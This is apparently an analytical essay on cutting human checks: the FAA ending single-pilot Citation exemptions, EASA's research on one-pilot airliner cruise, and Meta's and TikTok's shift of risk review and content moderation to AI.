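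The FAA's comparison was a good one because the aircraft were almost identical, so any large difference in accidents would probably have come from the number of pilots or the sort of people who flew alone. But one-pilot Citations had been in service for only seven years and cannot have had many accidents, so finding no difference proved little. The same was true of the presidential task force's accident rates three years earlier.

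The promised data could have made up for this. The FAA would have needed to know how many hours pilots flew alone under the exemption, how many accidents they had, and the same figures for two-pilot crews in the same models. When it finally compared accident rates in 2026, it divided the number of accidents by the number of aircraft instead of by hours flown.

### From the manufacturer to the training providers

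The exemption became routine. In March 1995 the FAA extended it again, as No. 4050H, for pilots who met certain experience and training requirements. Four years later Cessna petitioned for the same exemption for a larger jet, the Citation Excel, and the FAA (1999) published the petition for comment. The exemptions did not cover the Excel in 2026.

Other companies wanted exemptions too. M. Shannon & Associates requested one for itself and certain Citation operators, and the request appears in Aviation Week's *Petitioner*. The FAA eventually began granting exemptions to training providers. A provider would train a pilot, test him and sign his logbook, and he could then fly the covered models alone.

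Sprinkle's *CESSNA 550 Citation II Weight And Balance* summarises the conditions of one such exemption from 2015, held by a provider called VUE:

- at least 1,000 hours of flying, including 500 in turbine-powered airplanes and 50 at night
- training by a VUE instructor, and a proficiency check within ten days of finishing it
- an autopilot that can follow an approach to the runway, and a boom microphone, which leaves the pilot's hands free
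- no charter flights

These conditions are sensible for a pilot who has to do all the work himself, but they do much less to replace the second pilot's checks on him. An autopilot will hold the wrong altitude if the pilot selects it, and the conditions did not provide anyone to land the aircraft if he collapsed. Cross-monitoring ended completely on these flights, as it already had on the 501.

The providers also asked for changes to the conditions. In 2014 CAE SimuFlite, a training company, wanted its pilots to get credit for ground training they had already done on the aircraft's systems, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received* (2014). That may have been reasonable, since it would save pilots from repeating the same training. But the discussion was now about how to run the arrangement, and the FAA had still not established whether flying with one pilot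 was as safe as flying with two.

Cessna had delivered 1,718 jets of the exempted models by the end of 2008, according to *Overview of the Entry into Service of Part 23 Jets* (GAMA, 2009). GAMA, the manufacturers' association, used them to argue that single-pilot business jets were nothing new. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) puts the number affected by the FAA's decision at roughly 1,250. Both figures count aircraft that one pilot could have flown alone, though some may always have had two pilots.

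### What the FAA found

In 2024 the FAA learned that some organisations without an exemption were offering training under somebody else's. It began an in-depth review and found several kinds of violation:

- Providers had kept incomplete records.
- They had given required flight training in a ground-based training device, which the conditions did not allow.
- Examiners, whom the FAA authorises to test pilots on its behalf, had carried out improper checks, and some had falsified records.

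The FAA took away the authority of the examiners involved in falsification. Fourteen providers held exemptions under Part 61, the general rules for pilot training, and 13 of them lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. Some had broken the conditions of their exemptions and others had not answered the FAA's requests for information, but the agency did not say how many did each. The 14 do not include the pilot schools and training centres that held exemptions under other parts of the rules.

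The FAA mentioned two recent accidents. In May 2025 a Citation crashed near San Diego, killing all six people on board and injuring eight on the ground. An examiner employed by one of the Part 61 providers had given the pilot an improper check six months earlier. In December a Citation II crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing seven, including the retired racing driver Greg Biffle. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the pilot, Dennis Dutton, was fully qualified, but that his son, the other pilot on board, was not qualified to act as second in command.

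Neither accident is good evidence about the exemptions yet, because investigators had not determined a probable cause for either when the FAA published its notice. In the Statesville case, the FAA did not say that Dutton had a single-pilot endorsement. If he had none, the flight broke the ordinary two-pilot rule, and ending the exemptions does not change that rule.

### Twice the accident rate of what?

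The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents and reported that, among Citations flown by one pilot, Part 25 aircraft had about twice the accident rate of Part 23 aircraft. It published the ratio without the number of accidents or aircraft in either group.

Since both groups in the notice's comparison flew with one pilot, it does not show what a second pilot would have added. According to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told an industry convention that the rate was more than twice that of two-pilot operations. FLYING Magazine's summary of Godlewski's *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (2026) also describes the comparison as one with two-pilot operations. If the FAA has such a comparison, it would be far more useful than the one in the notice.

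The aircraft also differed. The Part 23 group included the 501 and 551, but also the CitationJet family, which dates from 1992, and the Mustang, from 2006. Newer cockpits may be easier for one person to manage. Comparing only the 500 with the 501, or the 550 with the 551, would have avoided most of this problem but left fewer accidents to count.

Then there is exposure. The FAA divided accidents by the number of aircraft, so a jet that flew every day counted the same as one that sat in a hangar. The ratio per flight hour is

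ratio per hour = 2 × (hours per Part 23 jet / hours per exempted jet)

where the hours are those flown with one pilot. Suppose the exempted jets averaged 150 such hours a year and the Part 23 jets 250. The exempted jets would then have 3.3 times the accident rate per hour. If the averages were the other way round, the ratio would be only 1.2. These figures are invented but not far-fetched, since GAMA reported that three in four CitationJet owners expected to fly between 100 and 300 hours a year.

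The FAA also had to assume how many pilots were on board in some accidents, and it described its assumptions as conservative. Analysts in 1981 had lacked the same information.

Without the accident counts, it is harder to tell whether the doubling was due to chance. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the 737, two fleets of equal size would need about 24 accidents against 12 before a doubling could be distinguished from chance. The FAA may well have counted that many over 18 years. A doubling is large enough to justify an investigation, and a regulator need not wait for perfect data before acting on falsified training records, but the figure is a poor estimate of how dangerous the exemptions were.

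### The industry's reply

The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), which represents users of business aircraft, and Citation Jet Pilots, an owners' group, objected to the evidence and to how quickly the FAA acted. The FAA put the notice on public display on 25 September and made it effective four days later, without contacting the affected operators directly. Citation Jet Pilots filed freedom of information requests for the data.

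On 29 September the two groups wrote to the FAA asking for a delay of at least 90 days, the underlying accident data and a joint working group, according to Ryan (2026), in *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*. They wanted compliant operators to keep flying with one pilot in the meantime, and pointed out that the FAA could still act against individual offenders. They argued that it was difficult to tell compliant operators from offenders without the data.

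Their members had an interest, since a second pilot costs money and an owner may have bought the jet because he could fly it alone, but they were right to ask for the data. The argument for a delay was weaker. Where records are false or missing, the FAA cannot easily tell which pilots were properly trained, and a pilot may not know that his own check was improper. Requiring a second pilot while the FAA checked was inconvenient, but owners could still use their aircraft.

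At the NBAA's convention in October, Bedford conceded that the FAA could perhaps have worked better with the industry. He showed interest in an alternative that combined extra training with a supplemental type certificate, the FAA's approval for modifying an existing aircraft. Kristie Greco Johnson of the NBAA told him that some other countries had used this method. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) and AIN reported that Bedford insisted on an equivalent level of safety, and that by late October the FAA had announced neither a policy change nor a timetable.

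### One pilot or broken conditions?

Several comparisons could help separate the effect of flying alone from the effect of poor training.

| Comparison | What it would mainly test |
|---|---|
| Exempted models with one pilot and the same models with two | The second pilot |
| Properly trained pilots and improperly trained ones, all flying alone | The training and checks |
| Models 500 and 501, both with one pilot | Flying under an exemption instead of a one-pilot certificate |

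The first comparison would partly reflect pilot experience, since owners who fly themselves may have less of it than professional crews. The FAA could attempt the second by matching pilots who had accidents to the providers in its review, but incomplete records would limit it.

The published evidence is stronger against the training system than against flying alone. The FAA documented improper training and false records, and its accident comparison held the number of pilots constant. It also still allows one pilot to fly the 501 and 551. If Cessna's conversion is still available, the owner of a suitable Model 500 could regain permission to fly alone largely by changing the placards. That would be hard to defend if the danger came simply from the lack of a second pilot.

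But the two causes also interact. Suppose that a well-trained pilot makes four serious errors in a year's flying, a badly trained one makes ten, and a second pilot would catch half of them. Removing the second pilot then lets through two more errors by the well-trained pilot and five more by the badly trained one. Removing the second pilot therefore does more harm when training is poor, so the blame can't be divided into fixed shares for each cause.

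### Why the review took four decades

The FAA was supervising the wrong party, because the exemption each pilot needed was held by the training provider, which had no further involvement once it had signed his logbook. The FAA acknowledged that a pilot would probably not know if the exemption had expired and might keep flying alone illegally. An airline that holds an exemption, by contrast, remains responsible for its pilots and can stop them from using the exemption.

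The FAA could extend an exemption or adjust its conditions one petition at a time without returning to the question it had left open in 1984, so the repeated renewals did not amount to a safety review. The FAA's history of the exemptions mentions no accident analysis before the recent one, which covered only the years since about 2008 and so missed the first 24. Each year without an obvious disaster also made the arrangement look more normal, as GAMA's argument in 2009 illustrates.

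GAMA did see one weak point. It wanted industry and government to look at whether examiners were testing pilots of very light jets consistently, though it ranked this last of three priorities and opposed standardising the training itself. Very light jets were a different group of aircraft, but the same kind of examiner tested their pilots.

The FAA began its review in 2024 because of a report of unauthorised training, not a warning from its accident data. Even then it moved slowly. The improper check of the San Diego pilot took place around November that year, and more than a year later the FAA was still inviting comments on a request for a single-pilot exemption from SIMCOM, another training company. Comments were open until 12 January 2026, according to PRIA's *SIMCOM Seeks FAA Waiver for Easier Pilot Training Sessions*.

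The reversal was practical because Citations still had a second pilot's seat and controls, whereas an airline that wanted flight engineers back on the 767 would have had to rebuild the cockpit. Exemptions also expire, so the FAA could refuse to extend them. A supplemental type certificate would require the FAA to examine the modified aircraft more thoroughly at the start, but these certificates normally don't expire, so the FAA would lose a regular occasion to review whether one pilot had been enough.

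## The proposal to leave one pilot at the controls

Since 1989 even the largest new airliners have needed only two pilots. Manufacturers have now proposed extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot would be alone at the controls for parts of the cruise while the other rested. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), which might follow later, one pilot would fly the whole way alone.

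The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has put both ideas aside for now, because researchers could not show that eMCO would be as safe as flying with two pilots. The evidence on the third crew member was also incomplete in 1981, but this time the gaps were treated as a reason not to reduce the crew.

### Who asked for it

Very long flights carry relief pilots, but eMCO would let two pilots fly some of those routes without them. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), the union's case against smaller crews, says Airbus announced the idea. By 2021 Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on flying the A350, a long-haul jet, this way. In 2022 more than 40 countries, including Germany, Britain and New Zealand, asked ICAO to help make it safe to fly with one pilot at the controls.

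Harris (2023) reported in *Single-pilot airline operations* that most major manufacturers and suppliers of cockpit electronics were working on single-pilot aircraft. In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have supported research on cargo aircraft flown by one pilot with help from a computer and a remote pilot. Congress left the provision out of the final law after ALPA campaigned against it.

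According to EASA, European law requires two pilots at their stations on commercial flights in every jet and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers therefore had to persuade the regulator to change the rule, and EASA commissioned research on whether it should.

### Lower costs and longer rest

The original motive for single-pilot airliners was financial, and a feared shortage of pilots became another, according to *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute. NASA gave the same two reasons for its research. In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that airliners with no pilots could save the industry more than $35 billion a year. That estimate is an upper limit on the savings from removing only some pilots.

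Airlines might be interested in eMCO because it would let them carry fewer pilots on long flights. As an invented example, suppose an airline needs eight crews for each long-haul aircraft and each pilot costs $250,000 a year. Cutting each crew from three pilots to two would save $2 million a year per aircraft, or $100 million for a fleet of 50.

The airline would save this money only if regulators also changed the limits on working hours. European rules generally let two pilots work up to about 13 hours, and longer if extra pilots are on board to relieve them. The main report of the EASA research, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), assumed that these limits would stay the same and therefore expected no economic benefit. The airline would still have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. ALPA calls smaller crews "extremely lucrative"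 for airlines, which would be true only if two pilots could work the hours that now require three or four.

Supporters also argue that eMCO would leave pilots better rested. If n pilots share a cruise and c of them must be on duty at any time, each can rest for (n − c)/n of the cruise.

| Crew | On duty in cruise | Rest for each pilot in a ten-hour cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Three pilots | Two | 3 hours 20 minutes |
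| Four pilots | Two | 5 hours |
| Two pilots under eMCO | One | 5 hours |

In theory, each pilot in a crew of two could rest as long as one in a crew of four, though not all of that time would be sleep. The researchers tested rest periods of two and a half hours, which included time to wake up, recover and be briefed.

Pilots already fly alone for short periods. European rules allow "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then takes another 20 to wake up properly. eMCO would replace the nap with a longer rest, on an aircraft designed for it. Cruise is also the quietest part of a flight, when the autopilot is on and the aircraft is high enough to give the pilot time to deal with trouble. Some aircraft can already descend by themselves when the cabin loses pressure, or steer away from another aircraft on a collision course. A few small aircraft can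 land themselves if the pilot stops responding.

*Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, argues that smaller crews could save money without making flying less safe if airlines introduced them properly. *Enhanced ground support*, which draws on four NASA simulations, proposes that automation do much of the checking and that staff on the ground help in an emergency. It also explains that crews have not already shrunk below two because each pilot makes up for the other's mistakes and can take over if the other collapses. Any replacement for the second pilot would have to do both.

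### The EASA study

EASA gave the research to the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which worked with the Italian firm Deep Blue, the German Aerospace Centre and others. They listed situations a crew might face in flight, such as an engine failure, a sick passenger or closed airspace, and described how two pilots deal with each. Then they considered what would change if one pilot were alone at the controls while the other slept.

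They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers and surveyed European pilots. They also ran two simulator experiments, one in an A320 on sleep, fatigue and boredom, and one in an A350 on equipment failures and emergencies. The manufacturers told them what the new aircraft should be able to do, but gave no details of the systems that would do it.

Incapacitation was the most obvious problem. If the pilot at the controls collapses, a system has to detect it, keep the aircraft steady and wake the other pilot. Rutten and colleagues wanted the system to do this as well as a second pilot in the next seat would. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that the other pilot was subtly incapacitated. No existing instrument detects every kind of incapacitation. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but perhaps not reliably through sunglasses or in poor light, and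 pilots are unlikely to accept sensors on their bodies. A computer could check for unusual control inputs, but in cruise a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time.

A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot is equally likely to collapse at any point between visits, the average delay is

15 / 2 = 7.5 minutes

which is five times as long as a colleague took in the simulation. The attendant might also miss a pilot who was confused but awake, and cargo flights have no attendants.

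Sudden medical collapse is rare, at less than one case in a million flight hours, but milder incapacitation is much more common. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) used survey answers from more than 4,000 pilots, who had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. That rate is rough, because the survey relied on pilots' memories and did not define the term, and the answers probably include extreme tiredness. But subtle cases are the hardest for a machine to detect.

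Fatigue was a problem for the pilot left at the controls. In the A320 simulator, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the eMCO period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The pilots were also bored throughout. Their workload was comfortable or lower, so the kind of workload test used since 1965 would not have revealed the danger.

A pilot woken to help can be groggy for up to 35 minutes, a state called sleep inertia, and people are poor at judging how badly it affects them. Pilots in the A350 experiment found it hard to keep a newly woken colleague out of decisions for a fixed period, especially if that colleague was the captain. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

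The A320 experiment was more encouraging. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted eMCO period as they did without one. But the experiment was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews also said they had difficulty working as a team again.

Rutten and colleagues found no replacement for cross-checking. A computer can check predictable tasks, such as whether a pilot has set a switch correctly, but it cannot check every decision. In the A350 simulator, one pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. The pilots corrected the mistake only when the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together.

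Going to the toilet would be difficult. The pilot at the controls would have to stay strapped in for the whole shift of up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots take a break about every two hours on average. A pilot who could not wait would have to hand the aircraft to a colleague who had just woken up.

### One pilot for the whole flight

Single-pilot operations would be harder still, because there would be no second pilot to wake. Near the ground, a system would have to detect almost instantly that the pilot was incapacitated and finish the take-off or landing by itself. An aircraft that could do this would be able to fly without a pilot. The pilot would be there mainly to make decisions when something unexpected happened, after hours of having little to do.

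A pilot on the ground could help, but giving each flight its own would save little. One ground pilot could instead watch several flights and assist whichever was in trouble. If ten flights each needed help 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, two or more would need it at once only about 0.4 per cent of the time. But a storm or a failed radio link could affect many flights together. Ground pilots would also get bored, and hackers might attack the link.

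### "Not demonstrated" and "unsafe"

In June 2025 EASA reported that it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that eMCO would be as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA said this finding took current cockpits as its reference and held within the limits of the research.

The researchers did not show that eMCO is unsafe. They did not estimate how many more accidents it would cause, and they tested pilots in cockpits built for two. They also could not judge the manufacturers' planned safeguards without knowing how those would work. A better monitoring system might solve part of the problem, but eMCO might also prove as dangerous as the unions say.

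The finding was also specific to eMCO. Gilbert's news report on the result, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, quoted the sentence with "one-pilot crew operations" in place of "eMCO", which could lead readers to think that EASA had rejected flights with only one pilot on board. That is a different proposal, which the researchers covered in a separate report.

EASA's standard was an equivalent *overall* level of safety, so a benefit in one part of the flight could offset a loss in another. Suppose that 10 of every 100 accidents begin in cruise and 60 during approach and landing. If eMCO doubled the accidents in cruise, better-rested pilots would have to prevent one in six of the approach and landing accidents to make up for it. But Rutten and colleagues could not say whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested, so nobody knows how much of the loss this would offset.

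### Two pilots, one resting or one alone

NASA and the FAA had already compared crew sizes directly, in an experiment published in 2016 and 2017. The 1981 task force had thought it impractical to isolate the effect of crew size in this way. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator between Denver and Albuquerque, with a live controller and other traffic on the radio. The researchers compared three arrangements:

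- two pilots on duty throughout
- two pilots, one of them resting in the cockpit with sight and sound blocked, who could return two minutes after being called
- one pilot alone

The crews made ordinary flights and then dealt with six kinds of failure, including a fuel leak, false airspeed readings and a rudder control that moved by itself. According to *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018), two-pilot crews followed checklists more accurately and kept closer to the intended flight path. During failures, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than either kind of two-pilot crew. When their workload got too high, they dropped tasks and made mistakes. Crews of every kind made errors, but pilots flying alone made more than crews with a resting pilot.

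Etherington, Kramer and colleagues described the hardest failure in detail in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*. The aircraft lost both its main generators at night, in bad weather, with the backup generator already out of order. The pilots had no autopilot and as little as 30 minutes of battery power for their main instruments.

| Six flights of each kind | Two pilots | One resting at first | One alone |
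|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload of the pilot flying, out of 100 | 64 | 65 | 74 |
| Diverted to the airport with the best weather | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran off the side of the runway after landing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The differences in workload were not statistically significant for this failure. On average, crews with a resting pilot started the right checklist almost four minutes later than crews with two pilots on duty. All six lone pilots went straight back to Denver without looking for better weather.

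Werfelman quotes the main NASA report as saying that every crew landed safely, but one pilot forgot the flaps, landed at 200 knots instead of about 140, left the runway and steered back onto it. Every crew, including those with two pilots, had an unstable approach at some point below 1,000 feet, and none managed the cabin pressure properly.

With six flights of each kind, a single crew could change the picture. If crew arrangement had made no difference, the chance that all three diversions to the best airport would come from the two-pilot group is

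C(6,3) / C(18,3) = 20 / 816 ≈ 0.025

or about one in 40. That looks impressive, but the researchers compared many outcomes, and some were bound to look striking by chance. Controllers also failed to tell two early crews about the best airport when they should have.

The resting pilot had not been asleep and was back on duty in two minutes, so the experiment did not test sleep inertia, which would make eMCO harder. But the 737 also lacks the warning computers of newer airliners, which Etherington and colleagues thought would have made the emergency much easier. Pilots flying alone said safety was unacceptable even on normal flights, though they had a professional interest in that view. Pilots were more open to one of them resting while the other flew, and some thought it would help with fatigue.

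### A second person in the cockpit after Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The copilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and deliberately flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not break down the door, which airlines had strengthened after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out.

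Three days later EASA recommended that airlines always keep at least two crew members in the cockpit, one of them a pilot. When a pilot left, a flight attendant usually came in, which was already normal practice in the United States. In 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide after assessing the risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the requirement in 2017. German airlines argued that it had not made flying safer and had created new risks, because the door was open longer and more people had access to the cockpit.

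A flight attendant can see a pilot collapse, call for help and open the door, but probably cannot notice a wrong altitude setting or fly the aircraft. The rule put the attendant there only to guard against a pilot crashing on purpose, which happens so rarely that no airline could have learned from its own record whether the extra person helped. EASA acted quickly on a reasonable guess, then let airlines drop the rule based on another. The argument about the door was plausible, but it did not show that the new risks were bigger than the one the rule addressed.

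The case is relevant to eMCO because pilots would be alone for much longer. A two-and-a-half-hour shift is 30 times as long as a five-minute toilet break. Depending on where the bunk was, a disturbance in the cabin might also keep the resting pilot from getting back to the cockpit. EASA now says any future cockpit for smaller crews will need a way to prevent security threats.

### The unions' campaign

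ALPA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations lead a campaign, Safety Starts with 2, to keep at least two pilots in the cockpit throughout every flight. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined them in December 2026, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The federation's member unions, which represented nearly 16.5 million workers, had voted in 2024 to oppose eMCO and any later cuts.

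The unions openly want to protect jobs as well as passengers. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* describes smaller cockpit crews as the start of "automation-driven de-staffing" and warns that cabin crew, ground staff and controllers could be next. Their interest in jobs is a reason to check their evidence as carefully as the manufacturers'.

ALPA argues that a cockpit with one pilot awake is a single-pilot cockpit, whatever the industry calls it, and that eMCO would set a precedent for SiPO. The second point is reasonable, since EASA described SiPO as something it might allow later. ALPA also says that pilots deal with a malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, that they have dealt with about 50 million malfunctions, and that 99.9994 per cent of malfunctions do not lead to an accident.

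Those flights had at least two pilots, so the figures cannot show how well a lone pilot would have done. They do show that even a tiny difference in the success rate would matter. Fifty million malfunctions would lead to 300 accidents at a success rate of 99.9994 per cent, but 500 if lone pilots succeeded 99.999 per cent of the time.

Supporters of eMCO can reply that having two pilots in the cockpit does not guarantee that both are alert. Many respondents to the EASA survey said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so, and planned rest might be safer than falling asleep by accident. Supporters can also point out that ALPA opposed the two-person crew in 1981 and now defends it as essential.

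But losing the second pilot is a bigger step than losing the third. In all 51 cases on the FAA's list of airline pilots who collapsed in the 1980s, another pilot was there to land. Rutten and colleagues note that over the same period, 32 incapacitations on charters and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Those aircraft were smaller and less automated than an A350, so the comparison cannot give a rate for airliners, but it shows how important it is to have a second pilot within reach.

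### Where the burden of proof lies in late 2026

EASA has not permanently ruled out smaller crews. It is now focusing on a "Smart Cockpit", which would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness and health. Any such technology must first prove useful on ordinary flights with two pilots. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular uses of AI, as companies demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. In the United States, airlines still need two pilots, and the FAA has just stopped letting pilots fly some older Citation jets alone.

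The burden of proof fell on the manufacturers this time partly because of the law. In 1981 US operating rules already allowed airlines to use two pilots, so those who wanted a third crew member had to justify it. European rules now require two pilots at their stations, and anyone proposing to leave just one there has to show that the rule can safely change. EASA also set the standard of equivalent safety before the research began, whereas the FAA in 1981 asked only whether the proposed crew was sufficient.

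Experience also mattered, because two-pilot jets already had a long record by 1981. No airline has a comparable record with a single pilot at the controls of a large jet. Two-pilot airliners have since become so safe that a new arrangement has to match a very low accident rate.

Manufacturers could not meet that standard with accident statistics, because collecting them would take many years of flying with one pilot. They could instead test the Smart Cockpit with two pilots aboard. Whenever one pilot notices that the other is drowsy or has made a mistake, researchers can check whether the system also detected it, and how long it took. Airlines could have compared warning computers with flight engineers in the same way before removing the engineers' seats.

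## Automated risk review and content moderation at Meta and TikTok

An airline cannot fly without a required pilot until a regulator changes the rules, but Meta and TikTok could largely decide for themselves how many people checked their products and posts. In 2025 both companies gave more of that checking to AI. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, automated most reviews of changes to its apps, and TikTok cut the teams that look for harmful videos.

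### How Meta's review changed

A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has required Meta to review its products for privacy risks. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), which drew on internal documents, people used to do almost all of this work. Reviewers had to approve each new feature or change to an algorithm before a team could launch it. They considered whether it could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content, and debated how people might misuse it.

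In spring 2025 Meta began introducing a new process, which it expected to cover up to 90 per cent of risk assessments:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system immediately lists the risks and what the team must do about them.
3. The product team checks that it has met those requirements.
4. The team launches the change.

People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but this is no longer the default. The product team usually decides whether to ask for a human review.

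Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, said the aim was to simplify decision-making. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping people for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews that covered AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. These subjects are sensitive, though many changes within them are trivial, such as moving a button on a parental controls page.

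There is a good case for automating the trivial risk reviews. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless changes may not read the next one carefully, and two reviewers may treat the same change differently. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that a company needs AI if it wants reviews to be both fast and good, but that people still have to check the AI.

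The old reviewers did not belong to the team whose launch they could delay, and they could ask about things that nobody had thought to put on a questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks.

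The AI can make mistakes if people enter incomplete information, just as an inertial navigation system does if the crew enters the wrong starting position. If an engineer does not realise that a feature could reveal where children live, the questionnaire may not mention it, and the AI will then assess the product without considering that risk.

Meta said it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has reviewed. How much this helps depends on how many it audits and whether the auditors look beyond the questionnaire. Suppose that Meta makes 1,000 changes, that the AI handles 900 of them, and that five of those 900 are seriously risky. If auditors examine a random 5 per cent, the chance that they see even one of the five is

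1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Auditors would do better by choosing projects that involve children or location data, but the risky changes in the automated group are there because they did not look risky. NPR reported no results from the audits.

The privacy group EPIC argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI cannot assess such risks accurately, because the work takes expertise in several fields. It also criticises Meta for restricting its chatbots' sexual conversations with children only after news outlets had reported on them. That was a serious failure, but it is weak evidence for human review. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules that allowed romantic conversations with children.

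In October 2025 Meta cut an unspecified number of jobs in its risk organisation (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* reported that Protti told employees better internal technology and standardised processes had reduced the need for some roles. By then the new process had been in wide use for only about six months, and privacy problems may take years to come to light. In January 2026 Meta's leaders discussed a plan under which AI would let many of the company's teams shrink by 60 per cent, according to a Reuters report quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

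TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reports that Meta also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. That figure does not show how many risky changes the old or new reviews let through. Meta planned to leave decisions about products and data in the European Union with its Irish headquarters. If the Irish office kept more human review, Meta may be able to check whether the same features caused fewer problems in the EU than elsewhere.

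### TikTok's cuts in Berlin and London

TikTok's automated systems scan every video when a user uploads it. If a video becomes popular, the systems check it again, and a human moderator may look at it. Moderators also used to label examples that the AI learned from.

In July 2025 TikTok's Berlin staff went on strike over a plan to eliminate about 150 jobs by closing the department that moderated German-language content. heise online's *Berlin* reported that AI and outside contractors would take over the work. The strikers' union, ver.di, said in *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025) that working conditions at the contractors were much worse. TikTok told Euronews (2025) that it wanted to work more efficiently from fewer locations and was spending $2 billion on safety that year.

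The strikers' slogan, quoted in the European Federation of Journalists' *Germany*, was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!" They were asking for compensation, much as TWA's navigators did in 1961, and their claim could be fair whether or not the machines worked well.

In August TikTok announced cuts in London that put more than 400 jobs at risk. The Communication Workers Union said in *Tiktok Moderator Redundancies “Union Busting” And “Putting Millions At Risk”* that workers doubted AI could keep users safe. It also objected to the timing, because a vote on recognising the union was about to start. TikTok replied that technology would make moderation faster and more effective, and that automated systems already removed 85 per cent of posts that broke its rules, according to Ammon News' *TikTok to lay off hundreds of UK content moderators*.

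Sky News reported that agency workers in other countries would take over some of the London jobs, so AI did not replace all of these moderators. The likely savings are large. TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) found that some contract moderators in Colombia had earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, compared with about £2,000 in Britain. If moderation got worse after the cuts, it would be hard to tell whether the AI or the move to cheaper contractors was responsible.

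TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. The number of moderators fell by 41 per cent while the number of EU users grew.

### Why fewer moderators might be better

TikTok receives about 100 million videos a day. If each took 30 seconds to watch, people would need

100,000,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 830,000 hours

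to see them all once, which would keep more than 100,000 moderators busy for eight hours every day. No platform of this size could rely on people alone, and the unions did not ask it to. The dispute was about which videos people should see and who should check the machines.

People are also inconsistent. Suppose that two moderators each judge 90 per cent of difficult videos correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on only 82 per cent of the videos, including 1 per cent that they both judge wrongly. Moderators get tired and have little time for each decision, while an automated system applies the same standard all day, though that standard may be a bad one.

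The work can also harm the people who do it. In an interview for *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), former TikTok moderator Lynda Ouazar listed child sexual exploitation, terrorism, rape and self-harm among the things moderators had to watch. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Protecting workers from this material is a reason for automation that the aviation disputes lacked, because flight engineers did not need protection from what they saw on their instrument panels.

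Ali Law, TikTok's public policy director for northern Europe, told British MPs that moderators were reviewing 76 per cent less graphic content, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). This is good for the moderators, but it does not show how well the AI is working, because they would review less graphic content whether the AI removed more of it by itself or failed to recognise it and left it on the platform.

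### Automated removals, accurate removals and missed harm

TikTok's most prominent figure is the share of removals that machines make. It does not measure whether those removals were correct or how much harmful material stayed up.

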